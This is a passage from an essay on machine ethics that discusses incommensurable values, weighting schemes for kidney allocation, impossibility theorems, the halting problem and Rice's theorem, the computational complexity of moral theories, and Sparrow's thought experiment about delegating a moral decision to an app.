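Tests of language models give some indirect evidence of how they apply what they have learned to new cases. Lee and colleagues tested omission bias with newly written versions of their dilemmas, so the models couldn't simply have memorised the answers. The larger Llama model was consistent far more often than the 50% expected by chance, so it had learned something that carried over to the new wording. But the dilemmas came from an older collection, so the models may have seen similar ones in training, and consistency doesn't show that the answers were right.

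The models' preference for the word "no" may be a real-life example of the mistake made by the pupil who wrote 1004. It might come from their training to refuse harmful requests, though this is still a guess. If so, many of the training examples fitted both "avoid doing harm" and "say no", and the models partly learned the wrong pattern from good examples.

Better tests would use new cases that look similar but differ in what matters. One such case is the doctor who is delighted when her patient winces. A model that had learned only that enjoying someone's pain is bad would classify both her and the sadist as wrong.

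## Can different values be put into numbers and weighed against each other?

Bentham never made clear what unit his sum of pleasures and pains should use. A doctor can time a headache, but nobody can measure how many hours of headache are as bad as an hour of grief. Bentham was trying to measure only pleasure and pain. A hospital that allocates kidneys also considers fairness to people who have waited a long time, so someone has to decide how much waiting should count as much as a year of life.

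### What a single score requires

A single score gives each option one number, and better options get higher numbers. This works only if the options can be ranked in a certain way.

The ranking has to be complete, which means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. It also has to be transitive, which means that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

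Even a sensible-looking procedure can violate transitivity. For example, a hospital might rank three patients on three criteria and, for each pair, prefer the patient who does better on more of them.

| | Urgency | Waiting time | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Ben | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Cara | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Ann beats Ben on urgency and benefit, Ben beats Cara on urgency and waiting time, and Cara beats Ann on waiting time and benefit. No three numbers fit this pattern, because Ann's would have to be higher than Ben's, Ben's higher than Cara's, and Cara's higher than Ann's.

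Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite number of options can be turned into scores by counting how many other options each one beats. These scores give the order of the options but not how much better one is than another.

With infinitely many options, absolute priority can also make a score impossible. Suppose the hospital always prefers the patient who would gain more life, and uses waiting time only to break exact ties. If life gained can take any value on a continuous scale, no score can represent this ranking. For each amount of life gained, a patient who has waited briefly and one who has waited for years would need different scores, and the gaps between these pairs of scores couldn't overlap. Each gap would contain a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers) that no other gap contains. But a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so there can't be a gap for every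 point.

This hardly matters for a computer, which stores life expectancy in finite steps and can compare patients first on life gained and then on waiting time, without any score. The objection to absolute priority is moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the philosopher James Griffin called such priority "trumping", meaning that any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. A patient who would gain one more day of life than another would then get the kidney, even if the other had waited nine years longer. Most people who care about both values would presumably accept some trade-off between them.

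The usual way to trade off different values is a weighted sum, which requires even more assumptions than a score does. It treats an extra year of life as worth the same whatever else is true of the patient, which particularists would deny.

### Neither better nor equal

Philosophers have mostly attacked completeness. Joseph Raz described a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. The obvious conclusion is that they are equally good, but there is an argument against it:

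1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the two original careers were not equally good.

If a career in law and a career in music were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better career. For example, if both are scored at 70 and a higher salary lifts one to 70.1, that one now ranks higher. But most people who were torn between law and music would still be torn after the raise, which suggests that the two careers were not equal.

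Philosophers call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Options that involve different values aren't necessarily incommensurable. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) gives the example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which involve very different values but are easy to rank.

Raz thought that incommensurable options cannot be compared at all, and that a person has good enough reason to choose either. The philosopher Ruth Chang disagrees, arguing in *Hard Choices* (2017) that the options in a hard choice are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

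In her best-known argument for this, Chang compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they worked in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone quite bad. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that one small step along the series could not turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

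Arguments from small steps are risky, though. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but losing all of them does.

### Is the ranking only unknown or vague?

Some philosophers reply that one career is better, or the two are equal, but we can't tell which. Suppose you look at two large jars of coins and can't tell which holds more, and you still can't after someone adds a penny to the first. One jar must still hold more than the other, or they must hold the same number. The small improvement leaves you undecided only because you don't know how many coins each jar holds.

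Wang answers with the example of Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. The choice would still seem hard even if he knew exactly what he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, so the difficulty isn't only a lack of ordinary facts. He could still not know a moral fact, which is how much the fight against the Nazis counts compared with his mother's happiness.

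Other philosophers think the ranking is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it. Similarly, there may be no definite answer to whether law is better than music. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate. But he also rejects the main premise of the philosopher John Broome's argument that apparent incomparability is always just vagueness.

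Nobody has settled this dispute, and it affects what a machine should do. If there is a correct ranking that people don't know, a machine could try to estimate it. If the ranking is vague, a hospital can reasonably make it more precise in any way that fits the clear cases. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says a machine may toss a coin when it faces uncertainty, vagueness or options that can't be compared. But if the options are on a par, she thinks how they compare never justifies a coin toss.

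Wang thinks whether a coin toss is acceptable depends on what is at stake, and would happily toss one to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. Chang's rule against coin tosses also seems too strict when two patients are on a par for a kidney. A toss gives each of them an equal chance, which is a reason to use one even if their claims are not exactly equal. Chang could reply that this reason comes from fairness between the patients and not from how the options compare.

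### Where does the weight come from?

Suppose that patient X would gain 10 years of life from a kidney and has a waiting score of 2, while patient Y would gain 6 years and has a waiting score of 8. Let *w* be the weight on years of life and 1 − *w* the weight on waiting:

X's score = 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*

Y's score = 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 2*w*

X gets the kidney only if *w* is above 0.6, which means a year of life is worth more than 1.5 points of waiting. Nothing in the patients' data determines what *w* should be. If a better scan showed that Y would gain 7 years, only the threshold would change, rising to 0.67.

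Equal weights are not neutral either. With *w* at 0.5, Y wins by 7 to 6. But if the hospital records life gained in months, X has 120 and Y has 72, and X wins by 61 to 40 at the same weights. Bentham's missing unit causes the same problem, because a weight means nothing until someone has fixed the units.

The easiest way to get a weight is for someone to choose it. Wang describes how engineers do this for self-driving cars. The planner combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one number, and the engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests. According to Wang, nobody claims that the weights are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear the risks. The weights still affect how much risk a cyclist faces when a car overtakes her.

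Simply setting a weight is quick, and if the weight is published, others can at least criticize it. But the person who sets it may have no special authority to decide how much waiting should count.

Letting people vote on the weights seems more democratic. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which is responsible for organ allocation in the United States, has planned to rank patients by a composite score. Healio's *Continuous kidney allocation may be the future alternative* (2021) gives a proposed kidney score made up of ten characteristics, each multiplied by a weight, including waiting time, urgency, expected survival, distance from the donor's hospital and whether the patient has ever been a living donor. In early 2022, OPTN held a public exercise to prioritise such characteristics (OPTN, 2022). It used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people judge how much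 more important one thing is than another and weights are calculated from their answers.

A claim that survival is twice as important as waiting can be used as a weight only if it is clear whether the score counts survival in months or years. Voters therefore need to know the scale for each characteristic as well as its name.

Someone also has to choose how to combine the votes. Suppose three voters want *w* to be 0.3, 0.65 and 0.7. A majority vote would give the kidney to X, by two to one, but averaging the weights gives 0.55, which would give it to Y. Neither method is obviously fairer.

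The remaining way is to infer the weight from past choices. If a hospital once chose X over Y, its *w* was above 0.6. Suppose it also chose a patient who would gain 7 years and had a waiting score of 6 over one who would gain 8 years and had a waiting score of 3. The patient who would gain 8 years wins only if *w* is above 0.75, so the hospital's *w* was between 0.6 and 0.75. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, used this kind of approach to find scores that approximate the existing American rules for allocating lungs.

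This keeps a new system close to the old one, including any bias the old one had. Another problem, Wang points out, is that the record of a choice doesn't show how the person made it. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking hard. A program that treats an arbitrary pick as a preference will learn a weight that the person never had.

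None of these methods measures a correct weight. A vote might still make a weight legitimate, much as an election makes a government legitimate without proving it is the best one.

### Doing without a single scale

A program can avoid scoring everything by ranking one patient above another only when the first does at least as well on every characteristic and better on at least one. A patient who would gain 5 years and has a waiting score of 7 ranks below Y, who does better on both, but neither X nor Y ranks above the other. Computer scientists call the options that no other option beats in this way "Pareto optimal".

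Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues that applied this approach to liver transplants. They simulated hundreds of policies with past American transplant data and recorded each policy's total deaths, differences in access between regions, and transport distances. They could then discard any policy that was worse than another on at least one of these measures and better on none. They left the choice among the remaining policies to policymakers.

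The method avoids controversial weights but leaves many comparisons undecided. If patients had ten unrelated characteristics, with no ties, one of two randomly chosen patients would be better on all ten in only about one pair in 500. The method also can't rank Y above a patient who would gain 6.1 years and has a waiting score of 0, although an extra tenth of a year is surely worth less than eight points of waiting.

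Choosing freely among unranked options can also lead to a worse outcome. A hospital might replace policy A with policy B, which is on a par with it, and later replace B with a slightly worse version of A that is also on a par with B. Each step looks acceptable, but the hospital ends up with a worse version of the policy it started with. A program could prevent this by keeping a record of the options it has passed up and never choosing anything worse than one of them.

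Wang suggests using several weightings at once, an idea based on a model by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. They compare a person torn between options to a jury whose members each rank the options in a different but permissible way. Wang's program would rank one option above another only if it ranked higher under every weighting.

Suppose the hospital thinks any *w* from 0.5 to 0.7 is reasonable. X and Y tie only when *w* is exactly 0.6, so X scores higher under some weightings and Y under others, and the program reports a hard choice. If Y's waiting score rises from 8 to 8.2, the result still depends on the weighting, just as the person torn between law and music was still torn after the raise. If Y's waiting score rises to 12, Y scores higher under all these weightings. They also all put Y above the patient who would gain 6.1 years and hasn't waited.

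This approach seems to me the most promising, though it is a concept that Wang has not tested. Someone still has to choose the range, and a hospital that allowed only weights from 0.61 to 0.7 would not consider the choice between X and Y hard. But people can agree much more easily that a year of life is worth between 1 and 2.3 points of waiting than that it is worth exactly 1.5.

Language models are harder to classify, because they can describe a choice as hard. Wang replies that their developers train them by combining several goals into a single reward, so the trade-offs are made before anyone asks a question. He also says that no study has shown that a language model can tell incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. Such a study would be difficult because, as in the example of the two jars, a model that was only uncertain could respond to a small improvement in the same way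 as one that had recognised a hard choice.

### When good principles form a circle

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) describes cases in which no complete ranking of outcomes would be acceptable, whatever weights the different values are given. His examples come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

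Here is one of them with invented numbers, where a life at level 1 is barely worth living:

1. A million people live at level 100.
2. The same million live at level 101, and there are also a billion people at level 1.
3. Everyone in the second population lives at level 2.
4. Everyone in the second population lives at level 3.

The second population seems no worse than the first, since the original people are better off and the extra people have lives worth living. The third seems no worse than the second, because it is perfectly equal and a billion people gain. The fourth is better than the third because everybody is happier. By transitivity, the fourth is better than the first. But many people think a million wonderful lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. These four judgements rank the populations in a circle, so no single score can match them all.

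Philosophers have tended to respond by giving up one of the judgements. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful machine while people disagree so much about which judgement to give up. He also doubts that learning from human feedback would help, because people's answers would contain the same conflict. He would rather let the machine be uncertain.

One version uses a partial ranking, which leaves some comparisons open. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must stay open. If only the comparison between the fourth population and the first were open, the other three judgements would still imply that the fourth was better.

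In the other version, the machine gives each judgement a probability of being right. Any complete ranking must violate at least one of the four judgements, so their chances of being violated must add up to at least 100%. This means at least one judgement has a 25% or greater chance of being violated. In a circle of *n* judgements, at least one has a chance of 1/*n* or more.

The proof is sound, but it's less clear how much it matters for most machines. A program that allocates kidneys, for example, doesn't choose between populations of different sizes. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other values, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but he presents this as a conjecture. The theorems also apply to people, since the circle is made of human judgements. A health service that values treatments by the years of life they add, adjusted for quality, has the same problem even if people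 do the calculations.

Eckersley suggests several responses for a machine that is uncertain which option is best, including doing nothing, choosing at random, looking for a better option and asking a person. Doing nothing would give the machine an omission bias. He also describes a rule where the machine acts only if its top option is more likely to be best than the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. Somebody has to set the margin, and a wide one could send most decisions back to people.

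### Handing hard cases back

Chang thinks machines should hand hard choices back to people. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, she leads a project on systems that recognise when options are on a par and ask people to decide. If two job candidates were on a par, the system would flag them and the hiring committee would say which values mattered most for the post. The committee's answer would also change how the system handled later cases. The project was planned to last a year and use simplified "toy" models, so it is an early test of the idea.

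Chang told the student newspaper Cherwell that such a fix would be expensive but necessary (*Ruth Chang*, 2026). Her interviewer suggested that a machine that couldn't recognise hard choices would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compared such a machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice might be reasonable, but the child would miss the chance to make her own life.

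In Chang's view, people resolve hard choices by committing themselves. Committing to being a philosopher gives a woman a new reason to be one. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI gives the example of Harry, who is on a par with Tom and Dick until you commit to him and so make him the best person for you to spend your life with. People can also drift into a choice without committing to it.

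This is a plausible account of marriage and careers, but it applies less well to allocating kidneys. A woman may commit herself to Harry because it is her own life, but a surgeon's commitment to patient X gives patient Y no reason to accept the result. A hospital could commit itself to a policy that favours patients who have waited longer, but probably should do so before it knows which patients will benefit.

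Wang also argues that Chang, in her earlier work on AI, doesn't say which kinds of AI she means or explain why machines must recognise hard choices when we never asked this of older computer programs. He notes too that handing choices back to people can defeat the purpose of a machine. For example, a self-driving car would be dangerous if it returned control to its driver whenever two risks were on a par.

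Handing hard cases back to people also affects bias, because a small influence can settle a closely balanced choice. If a program decided the easy cases and left the hard ones to the surgeon, he would be making the decisions that his liking for one patient was most likely to affect. It would be safer to have a committee decide them in advance, as general questions about waiting and years of life, without patients' names.

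### Does measuring a value change it?

Even a carefully chosen score might change the values of the people who use it. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) defines value capture as what happens when someone with rich or still-developing values meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. He describes a couple on a European holiday who wouldn't go to the opera with a friend because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits. He doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

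His main evidence is a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking them, students often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because some schools concentrated on research and others on corporate law or helping the local community. Afterwards, most students seemed to want simply to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Many schools gave up their distinctive missions because pursuing them meant falling in the rankings.

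Incentives explain some of this, because employers and donors also read rankings. But they don't seem to explain how governments responded to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who found that governments became very keen to improve their positions even though no concrete reward depended on them. The committee behind the index had published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, but the report was mostly ignored.

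The same could happen in a hospital. Staff might start by using a score to help find the patient with the strongest claim, and after ten years come to think that the strongest claim just means the highest score. They would still talk about fairness. Nguyen calls this "application capture", because people describe their values as before but apply them by looking at the number.

Raz had a related worry about money. If someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you will probably be indignant, and not because the sum is too low. Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have a companion. On this view, a program that put a price on companionship would be measuring something other than companionship.

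Some critics similarly argue that equity means attending to each person's circumstances, and that no weighted comparison of recorded features can do this because numbers can't fully describe a person. They would still object if a hospital began recording why patients missed dialysis, since that would only add more features to the comparison.

But institutions run by people already score and rank, as in Nguyen's examples of law schools and governments. According to OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation*, each factor in its planned system gets a weight, and no single factor decides who gets an organ. A committee that refused to use numbers would still have to choose who gets a kidney. Choosing one patient over another once might not commit its members to any exchange rate between waiting time and years of life. But if they treated similar patients alike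 for several years, an outsider could work out roughly what rate they were using.

This reply shows that scoring is not a fault unique to machines, but it doesn't show that scoring is harmless. Nguyen accepts scoring under some conditions. Someone who wants to be healthier can aim for a daily step count, as long as she sometimes asks whether she feels better and changes the target if she doesn't. A hospital could treat its score the same way, by regularly reviewing cases in which staff thought the highest-scoring patient was the wrong choice. Finding no such cases for years could mean that the score is excellent or that staff have stopped looking for them.

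## Does the theory of computation limit what a machine can decide in ethics?

Even if a hospital has agreed on its principles and the weight of each one, a program still has to work out what they imply in each case. Some writers argue that there are mathematical limits on its ability to do this. Some questions have no step-by-step procedure that always answers them correctly, and others have one that would take too long to use.

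### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop, such as one that counts to ten, while others run for ever, such as one that keeps adding 1. It can be hard to tell which kind a program is. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Whether it ever stops depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

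The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can take any program, with any input, and always report correctly whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give a short proof, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose someone has written the procedure. Call it Checker.
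2. Use it to build another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input. Contrary runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text. If Checker reports that it would, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker reports that it wouldn't, Contrary stops.
3. Now give Contrary its own text. If Contrary stops, Checker must have reported that it wouldn't. If Contrary runs for ever, Checker must have reported that it would stop.
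4. Either way Checker is wrong, so it isn't the procedure we supposed it was.

Running a program and waiting won't always tell us whether it will stop. If it stops after an hour, we have the answer, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

### From programs to poison

A device could be built to release poison into a crowded room if and only if some program P stops. Switching it on would be deadly if P stops and harmless otherwise, so judging this case doesn't require settling a moral disagreement. But no procedure can judge every such device correctly. If one could, we could find out whether any program stops by describing a device connected to it and using the procedure to check whether switching the device on is harmless. That would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

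Englert and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a robot guard must decide whether to release an engineer with a criminal past who has written the software for a railway switch. The robot should hold her if the software could ever send a train towards workers on a closed track, and otherwise let her go. It has the complete code, and one of its two choices is clearly right, yet no program could make the right choice every time.

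This remains true even if the engineer guarantees that her software always responds quickly and so can't get stuck in a loop. For any program B, she could write software that runs the first *n* steps of B when it receives a sequence of *n* signals. If B has stopped by then, the software sends the train at the workers, and otherwise it sets the switch safely. Each run is short, but the software is safe for every possible sequence only if B never stops. A robot that could always recognise safe software could therefore solve the halting problem.

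The robot could try longer and longer sequences and would eventually catch any dangerous program, but it would never finish clearing a harmless one, so an innocent engineer might stay in custody for ever.

The railway company has an easier choice than the robot. It can refuse to install software unless the engineer supplies a safety proof that a computer can check in a limited time. The company would reject some safe software, but that costs only money. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar rule requiring makers of autonomous machines to provide a specification, the program, and a computer-checkable proof that the program meets the specification. Someone would still have to write the specification, which is difficult if morality can't be reduced to rules.

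They also worry that a government could excuse a war crime by an autonomous weapon as a provably unavoidable exception. The theorem would not support that excuse, because it shows that every program fails in some cases of this kind, but not that the attack was one of them.

### Can anyone test whether a program is ethical?

No general procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will halt. Rice's theorem extends this limit to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. "Gives only ethical answers" is such a property under any definition that some programs meet and others don't.

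The proof is another reduction. The construction depends on whether a program that runs forever without any output counts as ethical. If it does, then for any program P we can build a new program that runs P and then, if P stops, behaves like some unethical program. The new program is ethical if and only if P never stops. If running forever without output counts as unethical, we use an ethical program for the second part instead, and the new program is ethical if and only if P stops. In both cases, a test of ethical behaviour that worked on every program would solve the halting problem.

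A regulator therefore can't have one all-purpose test for ethical software. But regulators don't need to test every conceivable program, and some real ones are easy to check. If each of the nine factors in the bail score used in Wisconsin could take four values, there would be 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations, and a computer could calculate the score for all of them in seconds. A language model has far too many possible prompts to test them all, so its testers have to rely on samples.

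In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2023) suggests by analogy with Rice's theorem that moral language can never be decidable while people disagree about what moral terms mean. This doesn't seem to follow. Two people who disagree about whether "tall" starts at 180 or 185 centimetres can each apply their own definition with a tape measure. Rice's theorem would also still hold if everyone agreed on what "fair" means.

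### The drone that can't make up its mind

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, reaches the much stronger conclusion that machines which learn their moral principles from examples cannot reason morally. In his thought experiment, an armed drone is flying to destroy aircraft at a military base. Its learned commitments are to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. After it has decided to strike, civilians gather near the target, apparently as human shields, and it must decide again. If its new calculation never ends, it will carry out the strike without having reached a new decision.

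The argument runs as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, and in time to act on it.
2. To guarantee that the drone will do so, we would need a "Moral Checking Machine" that could tell in advance whether the drone's calculation would finish.
3. Because of the halting problem, nobody can build such a machine.
4. So nobody can guarantee that the drone will always decide, and it is not a moral agent.

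The halting problem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out one for this drone. Passamonti thinks nobody could predict whether the drone will decide, because nobody can understand principles that a machine has learned from data. But people can know that a calculation will end even if they don't understand it. Many neural networks do the same number of multiplications and additions for every input, so they always finish, whether or not anyone can explain their answers. A language model writes its answer piece by piece and could in theory go on indefinitely, but its developers can set a maximum length.

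Passamonti does not settle how far the argument applies to machines with hand-written rules. The halting problem gives no reason to trust these machines more, since a programmer can easily write an endless loop by mistake.

The drone's designers could also guarantee a timely response without any checker by adding a timer that aborts the mission if the drone hasn't reached a new decision within two seconds. The designers would have made a moral decision when they chose to abort rather than strike, much as a commander does by telling a pilot not to fire when in doubt. This answers an objection Passamonti might raise, that a timer running out isn't a moral decision.

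People don't meet the requirement of always deciding in time either, because they sometimes freeze, faint or hesitate too long. A soldier who once froze under fire is still a moral agent. Passamonti asserts without argument that a human operator would always decide, even if only to continue. Passamonti also accepts that the drone may be able to compute many of its decisions, so the argument shows at most that the drone, like its operator, might sometimes fail to decide.

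The theorem might also apply to people. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard could do better than the robot. If the guard's thinking is a kind of computation, he has the same limit. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding goes beyond computation, but even if he is right, someone would have to show that this lets the guard recognise every harmless program. For example, inspecting the program that searches the even numbers doesn't tell anyone whether it will stop.

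### Answers that would take too long

Strictly speaking, the halting problem doesn't apply to a real computer, because its memory is limited. A memory of *m* bits has 2^*m* possible states, and a program that returns to an earlier state, with no new input, will repeat itself forever. So if the program hasn't stopped after 2^*m* steps, it never will. But for a memory of only 100 bits, checking this could take about 10³⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. For real machines, the more serious question is whether a calculation is tractable.

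The computation needed for moral planning can grow just as quickly. If a planner can choose between 10 acts at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that compared a billion of them every second would take about 3,200 years. A computer a thousand times faster could plan only three steps further ahead in the same time.

Finding the best sequence can take far less work than comparing them all, though. If the value of each act doesn't depend on the others, the planner can choose the best act at each step and needs to look at only 200 acts in total. Often the earlier acts matter only through the situation they lead to. If there are 1,000 possible situations, the planner can work backwards from the last step with 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 calculations. It has to compare nearly all the sequences only if the acts affect each other in ways that have no useful pattern.

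Stenseke surveys which moral problems are hard in this sense. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and intractable if the time grows like 2^*n*. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no tractable solution.

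His results depend on strong assumptions. He assumes that someone has already turned the moral problem into a well-defined one, with clear inputs and a clear goal, which makes it easier than real moral problems. But he also makes the problem harder than it often is, by assuming that a moral theory demands exactly the best answer and by mainly counting the time needed in the worst case.

### Consequences, duties and virtues

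Stenseke considers a machine that judges acts by their consequences, and first supposes that it can instantly look up the value of any plan. Even then, a machine with 20 possible acts, each of which it can perform once, has about a million combinations to compare, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ plans if the order matters.

Without that help, the machine must also predict what will happen. In one of his examples, it must estimate the chance that a runaway trolley will hit people from facts such as whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, and how stressed the railway's staff are. This kind of inference is NP-hard in general, even if an approximate answer will do. It becomes easy when the causes form a chain, each depending only on the one before.

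Moral decisions are harder to compute when the world keeps changing. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any child who isn't being watched may be up to mischief. Finding the best way to divide the babysitters' attention is intractable, and so is finding a way that is guaranteed to come close to the best. When a planner has partial information and an unlimited future, no procedure can solve the planning problem in every case.

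Following duties looks easier to compute than maximizing utility. Stenseke cites Lindner and colleagues (2020), who found that a program can check a plan against some duty-based principles in time proportional to the plan's size, while the utilitarian check they studied was intractable. The difficulty is often a lack of knowledge rather than the amount of calculation. For example, Stenseke considers a version of the Golden Rule that requires checking each possible act against the preferences of everyone alive. With two acts, five preferences per person and 8 billion people, a computer could do the required 80 billion checks in minutes, but nobody knows all those preferences.

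Other duties require long calculations, such as a duty to follow the rules that would be best for everyone if everyone followed them. Finding rules that people have no reason to break, as with traffic lights, can be quick, but finding the set of such rules with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard for most of the large games researchers have studied.

Virtue ethics is about character, which Stenseke doesn't try to measure. He analyses only one thing that a virtuous agent needs, the ability to learn. Suppose a program is choosing between *H* candidate rules, one of which is correct. To find a rule that is wrong in no more than a share *ε* of cases, with a risk *δ* that unlucky examples will mislead it, a sufficient number of random examples is

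(1/*ε*) × ln(*H*/*δ*)

With a million candidate rules and both *ε* and *δ* at 5%, about 340 examples are enough. But if patients have ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 kinds of patient and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for saying yes or no to each kind. If the program treats all these rules as candidates, the formula gives about 14,000 examples, and the program would do about as well to memorise the answer for each kind of patient. Learning from a few hundred examples is possible only if the designers rule out nearly all the candidates in advance, and they may rule out the correct one.

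Stenseke concludes from this that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is reasonable if "perfect" means finding exactly the best answer in every case, but the conclusion matters less for many machines that people want to build. For example, a program that ranks 500 kidney patients by a score only has to calculate 500 scores and sort them.

### What makes an act right and how to decide

Philosophers also reply that a moral theory can state what makes acts right without being the method anyone uses to decide. Stenseke mentions that Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick all offered the utilitarian principle as a standard rather than a strict procedure.

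A utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one with the best consequences and also teach her children to keep their promises without calculating. This is a good defence of utilitarianism, because a true theory may be hard to apply. But a machine's designers still have to choose a method for it to use, and they might choose one that belongs to another theory. A strict rule about keeping promises could produce better consequences than a program that often predicted them wrongly.

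Finding the best possible method may be as intractable as finding the best act. But designers can still test two methods on the same thousand cases and keep the one that does better. Stenseke warns against "optimistic conservatism", his term for the lazier approach of trusting a rule because it has lasted. People may keep following a rule only because everyone else does, even if a different rule would be better for all of them.

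### Can a shortcut bring bias back?

When finding the best answer would take too long, programmers use shortcuts. Some of these guarantee an answer within a certain distance of the best one, but that distance may be large, and someone has to decide what is close enough. Stenseke notes that if the best plan has a moral value of 100, the best available approximation might reach only 50.

A shortcut can also get close to the best total and still be unfair. Say a nurse has one shift to visit as many patients as she can, out of 90 in a town and 10 in a village just outside it. Working out the best route takes too long, so a program always sends her to the nearest patient she hasn't seen. The best route would reach 80 patients, 70 in town and all 10 in the village. The program's route reaches 76, which is 95% of the best total, but none of them are in the village. The same will happen on the next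 shift if the nurse starts in town again.

This is a bias, since the error always falls on the same people, even if the programmer never thought about the village. The health service can correct it without finding the best route, by requiring a minimum number of village visits or having the program choose at random between several good routes. Random choice might not increase the total, but it would spread the missed visits around, turning some of the bias into noise.

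Deadlines have a similar effect. A machine that does nothing when it runs out of time has an omission bias by design, while Passamonti's drone, which strikes unless it decides otherwise, has the opposite bias. Designers have to choose a default, but they can pick the one whose mistakes are easier to undo. For the drone, that default is not to strike, because an air force can send another drone tomorrow but can't bring back civilians it has killed.

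### Do these limits favour people or machines?

People can't compare 10²⁰ plans either, and they seem to use shortcuts too. Stenseke cites a 2008 experiment by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues in which participants judged moral dilemmas while doing another mental task. The extra task slowed their utilitarian judgements but not their other judgements, which may have come from a quicker process than weighing consequences.

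A computer's speed helps less here than one might expect. If there are 10 possible acts at each step, a computer that considers a billion plans per second can look only nine steps further ahead than a person who considers one per second. An experienced nurse may make up for those nine steps by knowing which routes to ignore. A program could learn this from her past routes, but it could also learn her habit of leaving the village until last.

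I think these limits give neither machines nor people an advantage in principle, because both have to use shortcuts and either can have the better one. Machines are still easier to test in practice. An engineer can run the route program on a thousand invented towns and count the villagers it misses, even if its shortcut came from training and nobody can read it.

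## If a machine's verdicts were right, would its decision still lack something?

Suppose a program ranked kidney patients exactly as an ideal observer would. Judged against the correct answers, it would have no bias. The objections based on rules, weights and computation would no longer matter, since they only concern whether a machine could find the right answers. Some philosophers would still object to letting the program decide, because they think it also matters who makes a moral decision and why.

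### Adam's app

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) describes an imaginary son, Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If Adam tells them not to, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three other people. Zack is a philosopher who has argued that people should always do what is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. Adam can't decide. He installs an app that predicts with great accuracy what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night.

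Sparrow expects most readers to find this shallow, even if the advice was good. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate mortgage interest, and Charles, who trusts a mechanic about a noise in his car. If the mechanic is wrong, Charles can comfort himself that he made a sensible choice. If Adam comes to think that his father should have lived, he will feel remorse for what he himself did, whatever the app suggested.

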